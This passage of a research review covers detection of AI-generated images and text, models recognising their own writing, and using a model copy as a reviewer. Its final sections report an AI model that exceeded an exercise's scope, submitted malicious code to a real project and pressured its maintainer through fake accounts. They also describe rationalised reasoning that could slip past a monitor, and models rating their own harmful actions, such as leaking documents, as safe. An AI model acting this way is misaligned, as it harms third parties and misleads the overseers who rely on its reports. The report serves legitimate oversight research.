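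A detector could instead have told the photographs from the generated pictures by their size, since the photographs are more than 4,000 pixels wide and the generated pictures are much smaller. Pandey matched each photograph to the exact size of its generated counterpart in two ways, by shrinking it or by cropping it.

For each generator, Pandey took 200 generated pictures and their 200 matched photographs and passed a central crop of each through seven autoencoders. DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model with no training for this task, then processed every crop and its reconstruction. The score depends on how similar the two are in the model's middle layers:

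$$s_\ell(x) = -\log\big(1 - \cos(\phi_\ell(x), \phi_\ell(R(x)))\big)$$

Here $\phi_\ell$ is the list of numbers that summarises the crop at layer $\ell$, and $R(x)$ is the reconstruction. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a high score means reconstruction barely changed the crop. Pandey combined the scores from layers 10 to 18 and set the threshold so that 5% of the 200 photographs exceeded it. The table shows how many generated pictures also exceeded it.

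| Generator | Exact decoder, shrunken photographs | Near-identical decoder, shrunken photographs | Exact decoder, cropped photographs | Near-identical decoder, cropped photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5% | 21.0% | 100% | 16.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.0% | 26.0% | 100% | 16.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.0% | 16.0% | 94.5% | 42.0% |
| SDXL | 100% | 7.0% | 100% | 30.5% |

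The exact decoders caught 94% to 100% of the pictures, while the near-identical ones caught 7% to 42%. In the first three rows, the two decoders share an encoder, because Stable Diffusion 2's decoder is the original one with some further training. That training was enough to make each decoder a poor detector of the other's pictures.

The SDXL result needs more caution. Pandey wrote down predictions before scoring the pictures, and the one for SDXL failed: the SDXL autoencoder in the test caught only 7% of SDXL's pictures. Pandey then found that the official SDXL release contains a second version of the autoencoder, whose weights differ from the first version's by at most 0.042. The second version caught every SDXL picture. Choosing a decoder after seeing a failure can produce a lucky match, but luck is unlikely here because the second version caught at most 23.5% of any other generator's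 pictures when the photographs were shrunken. Someone could easily miss a match by testing the wrong autoencoder file from a generator's official release.

With cropped photographs, decoders from other generators sometimes also detected many of a generator's images. The older SDXL version's decoder detected 81% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, so a high detection rate alone doesn't identify the source. For all four generators, the exact decoder was still the best of the eight.

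The method had little success on the other generators, apart from Midjourney. OpenAI has released DALL·E 3's decoder, but it detected only 34.5% of the model's pictures when the photographs were shrunk and 38% when they were cropped. That decoder adds random noise, so it can't reproduce a picture exactly, and the online service may have used a different version. DALL·E 2 and GLIDE generate pixels without an autoencoder, and no decoder detected more than 44% of their pictures. For Adobe's Firefly, whose design is secret, the best detection rate was 8.5%.

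Midjourney's design is also secret, yet Stable Diffusion 2's decoder detected 91% of its pictures. Ricker and colleagues had seen the same match and suspected that the two autoencoders were similar. They suggest that a company could help people detect its pictures by publishing its autoencoder while keeping the more valuable part of the model private. Based on Pandey's evidence, the company would have to publish the exact version it uses and publish the new version after every change.

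### Using the decoder to make training data

A decoder can also supply examples for training a detector. Vesnin and colleagues passed about a million crops of real images through Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder and trained classifiers to tell the results from the originals. The classifiers could learn the autoencoder's traces without any generated images.

Pandey did something similar with 5,000 photographs and Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder. Reconstructions are slightly smoother than the originals, so a classifier might learn to flag any soft photograph. To prevent this, Pandey added blurred photographs labelled as real. One detector received only the picture, while another also received its reconstruction.

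Pandey first tested the detectors on GenImage, a benchmark with eight older generators, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector that received only the picture caught 87.5% of the generated pictures, and the one that also received the reconstruction caught 78.6%. SimLBR, a detector trained on 162,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, caught 85.3%. The autoencoder was therefore more useful for making training examples than for examining suspicious pictures.

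The picture-only detector caught 84% of the pictures from BigGAN, which has no autoencoder, so some of this success must have come from another difference it learned between photographs and generated pictures.

### Resizing, saving and blurring

People rarely see the file that a generator produced. Websites resize pictures and save them again as JPEGs, and either step can change the pixels enough that the decoder could not have produced the result. In the rounding example, processing might turn a generated 40 into 42, which rounding would change.

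Pandey found that shrinking pictures to three-quarters of their width and saving them as medium-quality JPEGs lowered the catch rates of the two trained detectors, by 19 points for the one that used reconstructions and by 22.5 for the other. A mild blur lowered them by 22.5 and 27 points, respectively. SimLBR lost less than three points from resizing and saving, and about eight from the blur.

Those figures for resizing and saving assume that someone resets the threshold using photographs processed the same way. Without that adjustment, the trained detectors flagged 15% to 19% of JPEG photographs instead of 5%. Pandey also retrained the detectors on processed pictures, which recovered part of the loss from those kinds of processing but didn't help with pictures from the web.

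Even high-quality JPEG compression weakens the exact decoder's advantage. After Pandey compressed GenImage's pictures this way, the original Stable Diffusion decoder detected 66% of the pictures from three generators that use it, while the near-identical decoder detected 52%. That gap is 14 points, compared with more than 70 on untouched files, although the two tests also used different collections of pictures.

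Handling blur involves a trade-off between flagging real photographs and missing generated images. In Pandey's test on GenImage, AEROBLADE flagged 48% of slightly blurred photographs as generated, because blurred pictures are easy to reconstruct. Pandey's method flagged only about 5%, because its score treats blur as a sign of a real photograph. This also means that anyone can hide a generated picture from it by blurring the picture a little.

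The signal mostly disappeared on Chameleon, a collection of pictures from the web. No single autoencoder caught more than 37% of its generated pictures. The trained detectors caught 34% and 49%, compared with 84% for SimLBR. Processing seems to be part of the reason. The detector that used reconstructions caught 75% of the pictures whose dimensions suggested they were unaltered, but only 42% of those that had almost certainly been resized.

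Every real picture in Chameleon is exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated pictures is, so a program could get an almost perfect score by checking only the width. Pandey made a version in which size doesn't help distinguish real pictures from generated ones, and SimLBR still scored 76%, compared with 38% for the detector that used reconstructions.

Ordinary processing also harms detectors that don't use reconstruction. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) reports that Twitter's image processing reduced the performance of three existing detectors of GAN images, which made it necessary to train a new classifier on pictures that Twitter had already processed.

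### Detectors without access to the generator

Outside detectors can match these methods even on clean files. In Ricker and colleagues' test, a classifier that Riccardo Corvi and colleagues had trained on pictures from an early latent diffusion model caught at least 99.9% of each generator's pictures, compared with a low of 96.3% for AEROBLADE. The classifier was also less sensitive to compression and blur, partly because its training included processed pictures.

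A comparison with SimLBR gives some idea of how much the exact decoder adds. On Pandey's full Synthbuster test, SimLBR caught 93% to 96% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.3, 1.4 and SDXL, and 74% to 78% of those from Stable Diffusion 2. The exact decoders caught 4 to 7 percentage points more of the pictures from the first three and 17 to 21 points more from the last. This comparison favours the decoders, which were given untouched files and a threshold set on the same photographs used to measure their false alarms. SimLBR was given JPEGs and used one threshold for all nine generators.

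How researchers prepare the photographs can change which detector does better. With shrunken photographs, Pandey's picture-only detector caught 84.5% of Synthbuster's generated pictures and SimLBR caught 80.3%. With cropped photographs and the same generated pictures, they caught 68.2% and 77.9%. Shrinking changes the fine detail of a photograph, and the picture-only detector is sensitive to that detail, so its threshold and results shifted much more than SimLBR's.

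The two approaches also make different mistakes. Pandey added SimLBR's score to that of the reconstruction-based detector. On Synthbuster with shrunken photographs, the combination caught 91.9% of the pictures, compared with 80.3% for SimLBR alone. On Chameleon, the gain was only three points. A decoder may therefore be most useful as a supplement to another detector, particularly when the original file is available.

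As with text, the hardest test for an outside detector is an unfamiliar generator. In *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted a model that handles both pictures and text. Their detector analyzes small patches at full resolution, the whole picture and an automatic caption. On ten generators absent from its training, its lowest accuracy was 85%, up from 70% for earlier methods. That is well below what an exact decoder can achieve on a clean file, but the detector works without anyone having to guess which decoder to use.

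### Face swaps and video

Reconstruction works best when a known generator made the whole picture and the file has not been altered. Deepfake videos often meet none of these conditions. *MRI-GAN* (Prajapati and Pollett, 2022) defines a deepfake as a video in which a program has replaced one person's face with another's. Most of each frame may still come from a camera, so a score for the whole frame mixes real and generated material. Video compression also alters every frame, and investigators may not know which program made the swap.

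A map of the reconstruction error can help with the first problem. When Ricker and colleagues had Stable Diffusion fill in a rectangle of a real photograph, the error was visibly lower inside the rectangle than around it. But they worked with still pictures and knew which autoencoder had produced the patch. A face swapped by an unknown tool in a compressed video would be a much harder case.

Researchers have mostly detected face swaps with classifiers that are separate from the generator. *Nearly Solved?* (2024) describes early detectors trained on examples from well-known face-swapping programs such as FakeApp. In Prajapati and Pollett's experiments, a classifier that examined individual frames was 91% accurate on the Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset, without access to the tools that had made the videos. Its training videos came from the same dataset, so that figure probably overstates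 its accuracy on fakes from a new program.

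## Can a model tell you whether it wrote something?

A chatbot keeps no record of the essays it has written for other people. If a teacher pastes an essay into a new conversation and asks whether the chatbot wrote it, the only evidence is the essay itself. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which tests language models' cognitive abilities, calls this task "amnesic authorship attribution".

A model's probabilities or activations can differ between its own text and other text even if the model answers incorrectly when asked whether it wrote a text. This implicit recognition is fairly well established. Spoken recognition, which means answering that question correctly, is much less reliable, and apparent successes often have a simpler cause, such as the length of the text.

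### Why the early studies disagreed

In 2023, Antônio Caiado and Michael Hahsler reported that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were good at detecting their own text, but Claude was not. In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues found that several models could tell their own text from a person's, and Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. But when Tim Davidson and colleagues asked ten models that year to pick out their own answers from other models' answers, they found no consistent ability to do so. The models tended to choose the answer they rated best, whichever model had written it.

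These studies differed in who wrote the other texts (people or other models) and in what they asked. Some showed a model two texts and asked which was its own, while others showed one text and asked for a yes or no. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) compared these designs directly in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, using 21 models and 250 requests for summaries, conversation, safety advice and code. For the single-text question, they told the model that half of the replies in the pool were its own. They also ran every test twice, swapping the order of the texts or the meaning of the answer codes, so that a model could not improve its score by habitually choosing the first option.

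Models did better on pairs than on single texts, but their scores on pairs varied more. Much of the variation depended on which of the two authors was the stronger model. St. Amand and colleagues measured strength with Elo ratings from Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two replies. Each 100-point advantage in rating raised a model's accuracy on pairs by about 15 percentage points. On the fitted line, a model was right 60% of the time when the two authors had equal ratings, about 90% when it was rated 200 points higher, and only about 30% when it was rated 200 points lower.

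A model that could not tell the texts apart would score 50%, so a score of 30% means that it can distinguish them but tends to claim the wrong one. This is probably because models claim the better text as their own. St. Amand and colleagues also asked which reply was better, and the results for one question accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the results for the other, depending on the kind of text.

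Most models still beat chance against equally rated authors, so differences in quality don't fully explain their accuracy. Qwen 3.0 80B's estimated accuracy against such authors was 78% on pairs but only 51% on single texts, while Claude Opus 4.1's was 72% on pairs and 62% on single texts. But these estimates adjust only for ratings, and equally rated models can still write replies of very different lengths.

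### Asking about a single text

The teacher has one essay, so the relevant question is about a single text. In the October 2025 study by Bai and colleagues, ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length and answered "Did you generate this text?" for each one.

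Average accuracy was 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, although longer texts contain more evidence. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%. The answers mostly reflected how readily each model claimed texts in general. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed any, while GLM 4.5 claimed nearly half of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered "no" about short texts and "yes" about long ones. Listing the ten possible authors in the prompt hardly helped.

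The models' written reasoning gives some idea of why they answer as they do, although it may not reflect how they reached their answers. In one case GPT-5 leaned towards "no", writing that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". That is a sensible policy for a chatbot, but it makes the answer useless as evidence. Bai and colleagues also suggest that developers may have deliberately trained some models not to claim authorship.

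When asked to name the author, the models chose a GPT or Claude model in 94% of their answers for short texts and 98% for long ones, though GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the texts. Their reasoning often linked good writing to a few well-known companies. GPT-5 attributed one passage to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y", but the passage was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the study. GPT-5 also dismissed its own name on the list as fake because, as far as it could tell, GPT-5 had not come out yet. A model finishes most of its training before the public has seen its writing, so it may have had little chance to learn what text under its own name looks like.

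Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found a similar pattern for code. Five models wrote short Python programs for three benchmarks. Each model then judged programs one at a time. A third were its own, so always answering "no" would score 67%. The study therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of its own programs that a model accepts and the share of others' programs that it rejects. Guessing or always giving the same answer scores 50%.

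Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% for every model on every benchmark. GPT-5 never answered "yes" in 1,668 tries. Grok 4 Fast had the highest score: on one benchmark, it answered "yes" for 89% of its own programs and 72% of the other models' programs.

### Choosing the longer program

The same models seemed to do much better when they had to pick their own program from a pair, but only against some opponents. The table shows five of the 14 pairings that Barkhordar and Thapa tested.

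| Model asked | Author of the other program | Correct choices | Pairs where its own program was longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 83.9% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 31.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.3% | 5% |

Across all 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own program was the longer one. Most models claimed the longer, better-documented program as their own. Claude Haiku would have appeared to recognise its own code if tested only against DeepSeek, but not if tested only against GPT-5.

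Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, documentation and type annotations from the programs and gave local variables generic names. The programs still worked, but GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 82% to 45%. A simple classifier trained on short sequences of characters still identified GPT-5's program in 94% of the same pairs, so the code contained plenty of evidence about its author that GPT-5's answers did not reflect.

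A model can also tell two styles apart but attribute each to the wrong author. When asked which of two programs Claude Opus 4.6 had written, GPT-5.3-Codex was right only 7.8% of the time. It usually picked the program with a documentation string, a short description at the start of the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 includes one in 98% of its programs, but Opus 4.6 included one in only 7 of 257. GPT-5.3-Codex may have relied on outdated information about how Claude writes, or it may have associated the more polished program with the stronger model.

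### Asking whether a human or a machine wrote it

A model might detect its own text well but be unwilling to claim it. Yuan, Guo and colleagues avoided this problem in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (September 2026) by asking the models only whether a person or a language model had written each text. Fifteen models each wrote 1,000 texts, mostly of 150 to 300 words, and then judged all 15,000 along with 1,000 human texts. The table shows the models' average F1 scores, grouped by model age, and the share of human texts they flagged as machine-written.

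| Models from | Own text | Text by other models of the same age | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 20.8% | 22.4% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 52.3% | 54.8% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 3.6% |

Newer models were far better detectors, but none of the 15 did best on its own text. Four were significantly better on their own text than on text from other models of the same age, and three were significantly worse. At the extremes, MiMo V2.5 Pro did 8 points better on its own text and DeepSeek-V3 did 11 points worse.

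Some of these differences probably arise because some models' text is harder to detect. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best detector overall, with an average score of 99.2%, but it scored 93.9% on its own text, its lowest result. Three of the other 2026 models, Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.6, also did worst on Gemini's text, so Gemini's low score need not mean that it is especially bad at detecting its own writing. An earlier study of six models reported that models detect their own text better than other models' text, but Yuan and colleagues found no such general advantage.

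The 2026 results mean that a current model may be quite good at judging whether a machine wrote an essay, at least if nobody has tried to disguise the text. But it would judge other models' text in much the same way, so its answer is little help in identifying which model wrote the essay.

### What the probabilities show

G. and Lindsey measured entropy instead of asking the models questions. In their May 2026 study, five chat models from different developers, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answered the same 20 prompts. Each model then read all five sets of answers, and the researchers recorded the average entropy of its predictions.

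Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers when tested on the answers of all five. If each model's lowest score had fallen on one of the five sets of answers at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 3,000. Testing every model on every other model's text matters because one model's answers might be easier to predict than the rest. If Llama's were, for example, all five models should have had low entropy on them.

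The effect was almost absent in models with about two billion parameters and grew with size. In models with around 70 billion, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) lower on their own text, which is equivalent to choosing among 10% to 33% fewer equally likely tokens.

Whether a model had lower entropy on its own text also depended on training. A base model had about the same entropy on text from its own chat version as on other models' text. G. and Lindsey followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through the stages that turn a base model into a chatbot. After training on example replies, it had lower entropy on its own text only when that text appeared in the assistant's part of a conversation. Training on preferences between replies extended the effect to its text outside that part. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then made the effect somewhat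 larger.

#### The role of surprise

The explanation that G. and Lindsey propose starts with surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token it has just read. Suppose the model's entropy is $H$ before it reads a token with surprise $S$, and $H'$ afterwards. They found that the relative change in entropy roughly follows a straight line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

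When a model reads tokens sampled from its own predictions, their average surprise equals the entropy, so the first term on the right averages zero. Another author's tokens often have a surprise above the entropy, which pushes the entropy up. $\beta$ was close to zero outside a chat but strongly negative in one, so in a chat entropy fell even when a token's surprise matched it.

The researchers tested whether surprise causes the change by altering the activations that track surprise. Moving them towards high surprise raised the model's entropy, and moving them towards low surprise lowered it. This supports the explanation, though G. and Lindsey say they have not worked out the full mechanism.

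"Recognition" may be too strong for this effect, since a model could be more confident after familiar text without representing anything about who wrote it. The averages also come from only 20 prompts and do not show how often a single text could be classified correctly. In the tests on OLMo's text described earlier, average entropy detected machine text slightly less well when OLMo computed it than when a small unrelated model did.

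### Do spoken answers use the same signal?

G. and Lindsey also tested whether a model can say which words it wrote, but their test differed from the teacher's question. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and started its reply with the words "Haggis is". The model then had to finish the answer and report whether someone had supplied the beginning. With short openings, it reliably reported this correctly for five of the eight topics they tried.

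To find out how, they replaced the model's stored activations for the question with those for a request to describe haggis. The model then almost always stopped reporting the planted opening, presumably because the reply now matched what it seemed to have set out to write. When the model had chosen its own food, swapping in the activations for a question about haggis could also make it wrongly report that its opening had been planted.

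The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model must have compared the reply with the stored question only when it was about to report. The researchers then split the effect of the swap into two parts. The part related to entropy and surprise did not change the report, and the other part reproduced the whole effect. From this they conclude that spoken detection and the fall in entropy have different mechanisms.

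An essay in a new conversation has no stored activations from the original request, so the teacher could not use this mechanism to find out who wrote it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tests authorship more directly and complicates the conclusion. The same Llama model read one-sentence news summaries and had to say whether it or someone else had written them. It gave the answer "me" an average probability of 0.85 for 20 summaries it had written and 0.16 for 20 written by people. This is the clearest success among the recent single-text tests.

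Here, pushing entropy-related activations strongly in the low-entropy direction made the model claim it had written nearly every summary, including the human ones, and pushing them the other way made it reject nearly all of them. The model's claims of authorship are therefore probably connected to its entropy, at least in this model. The connection is not simple, because the model rejected passages from Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, which it had memorised and could predict with great confidence.

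The model labelled summaries by its base version as its own about as often as it did summaries it had written, although the two models have different weights. It may have been recognising a kind of summary it could have written. The human summaries may have been easy to reject because they came from a news collection with its own style.

### Changing the answers by training or steering

A small amount of training can make a model better at saying whether it wrote a text. St. Amand and colleagues trained three open models on at most a few hundred labelled examples. The models generally improved on kinds of question they had not practised, such as judging single texts after training on pairs. They usually improved on new subjects too, although the gains were smaller for code and performance sometimes fell.

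The researchers also used the same procedure to train GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own, and this skill too carried over to new kinds of question. Training therefore seems to link the word "mine" to a style, whether or not that style is the model's own.

Steering, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to a model's activations while it runs, can change the answer without any training. Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery found a direction in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that was linked to claims of authorship. Pushing the activations one way made the model claim to have written a text, and pushing them the other way made it deny this, whether or not it had written the text. Steering therefore changed the model's answers without making them more accurate.

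Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, combined steering with a classifier (they are not the team behind AdaDetectGPT). Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model examples of its own text and of another source's text, each with the question of whether it wrote the text, and record the final layer's activations at the last token.
2. Find the main directions that describe the activations for each group, $V_s$ for the model's own text and $V_o$ for the other source.
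3. For a new text with activations $h$, compare $\|V_s^\top h\|$ with $\|V_o^\top h\|$, which measure how much of $h$ lies along each set of directions. The larger one decides who wrote the text.
4. Edit the activations so that the model gives this answer.

Average accuracy on single texts rose from 39% to 83% for Qwen3-8B, from 49% to 66% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 49% to 88% for a DeepSeek model of similar size. Accuracy varied widely by source. Qwen's text could be told apart from human writing with 99.5% accuracy, but from Llama's with only 66%.

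Zhou and colleagues describe this as awakening an awareness that the model already had. But the classifier labels the text in step 3, and step 4 only makes the model repeat that label, so someone who wanted to know who wrote a text could stop after step 3. The experiment does show that the activations contain information about authorship even while the model is giving wrong answers.

One proposed explanation is that information about who wrote a text gets lost when the model turns its activations into token probabilities. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because the probabilities cover a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, which is usually enough to reconstruct the final activations almost completely. But a yes-or-no answer depends on only two of those probabilities, and ordinary training does little to make those two depend on who wrote the text.

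Steering a model while it writes can also leave a signal in the text that a copy of the model can help detect. Ardoin and colleagues steered two instances of the same model in different random directions as they wrote. A classifier could then identify which instance had written a text from the activations of an unsteered copy. The classifier's F1 score was 99% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to everyday questions, compared with 85% for a model with one billion parameters. This could help a developer trace its own models' output, but only if it had steered the models when they wrote the text.

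### Recognising a voice

A system prompt such as "You are a pirate" can make a model fail to recognise text it wrote. G. had Llama-3.1-70B summarise 30 news articles in each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare. The model then judged, without a persona, whether it had written the summaries. In an initial test with ten personas, it assigned the answer "me" an average probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's.

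The assistant's answers were closely related to a difference in entropy:

$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{assistant}}(x_p) - H_p(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is text by persona $p$, and the two terms are the model's average entropy on that text as the assistant and as the persona. A large difference means the text is much harder to predict without the persona. Across the 22 personas, the difference correlated at −0.81 with the probability that the model claimed the text.

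The model could also judge summaries while playing a persona. The persona that had written a text was always the most likely to claim it, with an average probability of 0.78. But the pirate persona claimed the dragon persona's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

For the more distinctive personas, the best predictor of a claim of authorship was how much lower the model's entropy was as that persona than as the assistant. Using any other persona as the baseline gave worse predictions. This comparison resembles a likelihood-ratio test, with the ordinary assistant in place of the unknown human writer. G. suggests that the model may be doing something similar, but did not find the internal mechanism that would confirm it.

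G. and Lindsey found a related pattern in entropy alone. Llama's entropy was lower when it read a text under the same persona that had written it, and lowest when the ordinary assistant was both writer and reader. A chatbot might therefore not recognise an essay it wrote in an unusual voice at a student's request, even if it could recognise its normal writing.

### What a teacher learns from the answer

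Suppose the teacher thinks there is a 20% chance that the chatbot wrote the essay. In its best result on code, Grok answered "yes" for 89% of its own work and 72% of other work. If the chatbot answered "yes" at those rates, a "yes" would raise the chance only to 24%. GPT-5 always answered "no" on the same test, and a "no" from a chatbot that always gives that answer would leave the chance at 20%.

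Llama did much better on news summaries, and with its probabilities there, 0.85 and 0.16, a "yes" would raise the chance to 57%. An accusation based on that answer would still be wrong more than two times in five. On similar short summaries, the classifier that Ardoin and colleagues trained on a smaller Llama's activations separated the model's text from human text almost perfectly. Someone with the weights and labelled examples could therefore use the same kind of model to identify its text more reliably than the teacher can by asking it.

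## Can a copy tell when the model's work is wrong or harmful?

Suppose a coding agent writes 100 patches (proposed changes to a program) and 20 contain bugs. A perfect authorship detector gives all 100 the same high score, because the agent wrote them all. As a bug detector, it has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

The two tasks are also hard for different reasons. Authorship is hard to detect when people and machines write similar text. Whether a patch contains a security hole depends on the patch and the system it runs in, not on who wrote it. A reviewer that misses the hole lacks some knowledge, doesn't reason far enough, or doesn't look.

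This makes a copy's token probabilities less useful. They carry some information about correctness, since a model may be less confident when it is guessing. But for several models in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), asking the model to check its answers separated right from wrong better than the answers' average log-probability did. For identifying authorship, reading numbers out of a model usually worked better than asking it.

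### Why use a copy as a reviewer?

A reviewer has to understand the work, and a copy is exactly as capable as the model that did it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had open models solve nine kinds of problem and judge one another's solutions. Larger models and those better at solving problems tended to be better at judging solutions. When a developer tests its strongest unreleased model, a copy may be the only reviewer that can follow the work.

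Anyone who can run the model can also run a copy to check its work, without sending confidential code to another company. The copy has learned the same programming libraries and conventions, so it can often work out why the model took a particular step.

Some work is easier to check than to do. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but checking a finished grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes. Lu and colleagues found that review improved results most on puzzles like this and on mathematics. It helped less with factual questions, where checking an answer requires almost the same knowledge as giving one.

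A model that does a task well may not be equally good at checking its work, though. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce better answers did not make it correspondingly better at checking them, even on the same task. But training it only to check its answers improved its problem-solving about as much as training it to solve problems.

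### An attack that the model itself called harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

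In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published a study of that run. They replayed it in a simulator with no internet access:

1. They had the model's work up to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code condensed into a summary. Agents on long tasks routinely continue from such summaries when the full record becomes too long.
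2. They removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the maintainer was outside its scope.
3. They either let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the attack.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

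Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also often continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, possibly because it more often suspected that the exercise was testing its conduct.

This is partly good news for anyone considering a copy as a reviewer, because a model may take an action during a task and still object to it when asked to judge it. If AISI had asked Mythos 5 about each risky step beforehand, with the clarifications in place, its answers would often have been grounds for stopping the model.

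But the original run had no such clarifications, and with fewer than about four, Mythos 5 usually failed to give the right answer, so asking it during the real incident might not have helped. The model also had a summary of its own earlier work, which a fresh reviewer would not have had in that form. The experiment gives no false-alarm rate either, because the researchers asked only about a harmful action, and a model that called every action harmful would have passed.

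The results also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their own answers.

#### Answers that got worse during the task

Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave more bad reasons for thinking so. One of the most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also have such files.

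New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. The researchers showed Opus 5 the tool calls and their results, but not Mythos 5's reasoning. In 18 of the 25 runs, Opus 5 judged that the results counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, and in one run that they supported a link. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that Mythos 5 leaned towards conclusions that would let it finish its task. They call their evidence about the cause indirect.

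Given the same summary and questions, most of the other models consistently answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.6 were wrong most often. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain this, because Mythos 5 is more capable than other Anthropic models that gave fewer bad reasons. In this one case, a different model would probably have been a better reviewer than a copy.

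The incident also suggests a drawback to following the model's reasoning closely. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which, according to Anthropic's analysis, a monitor that checks transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5. The model's reasoning was wrong, but it made the actions look acceptable.

### Rating work in the conversation that produced it

Because the replay changed what the model knew, it can't isolate the effect of asking a model about its own work. Khullar and colleagues did this in March 2026 by changing only where the work appeared in the conversation. They compared three conditions:

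- **Neutral:** a user supplies the work in a new conversation and asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the work and rates it within one response.
- **Previous turn:** the work appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

The ratings, mostly on a scale of 0 to 10, measured how correct or risky the work was. Each comparison used the same work, so its quality or style could not explain a change in the rating. Khullar and colleagues define self-attribution bias as a more favourable rating in the same-turn or previous-turn condition than in the neutral one.

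They tested ten models, all since superseded, on two coding tasks and two tasks that involved taking actions:

- In the first coding task, models rated whether patches for real programming problems were correct. The problems came from SWE-bench, a public collection, and its automated tests supplied the right answers.
- In the second, the researchers planted comments in the code that asked for something unsafe, such as a pattern that lets an attacker send commands to a database. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, and asked models to rate the security risk or decide whether to approve the patch.
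- In the third, models rated the risk of actions in 200 prepared situations, half of which involved phishing or scam emails.
- In the fourth, a model handled a company's email under threat of replacement and could leak confidential documents.

AUROC for patch correctness was 0.99 in the neutral condition, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. The chance of rating a failing patch above a passing one therefore rose from about 1% to about 8% and 11%, respectively. AUROC fell mainly because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones.

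The effects on safety judgements could be larger. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the unsafe instructions. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral condition, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before answering did not consistently help.

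#### What triggers the bias

To test whether the conversational format alone makes work look better, Khullar and colleagues inserted one model's patches into another model's conversation as if the second model had written them. The AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. On the coding tasks, the bias was strongest when the reviewer was the actual author.

This makes the bias easy to overlook. A developer could measure 0.99 when testing a reviewer on a fixed set of examples from other sources, then get 0.89 when using it on the reviewer's own output.

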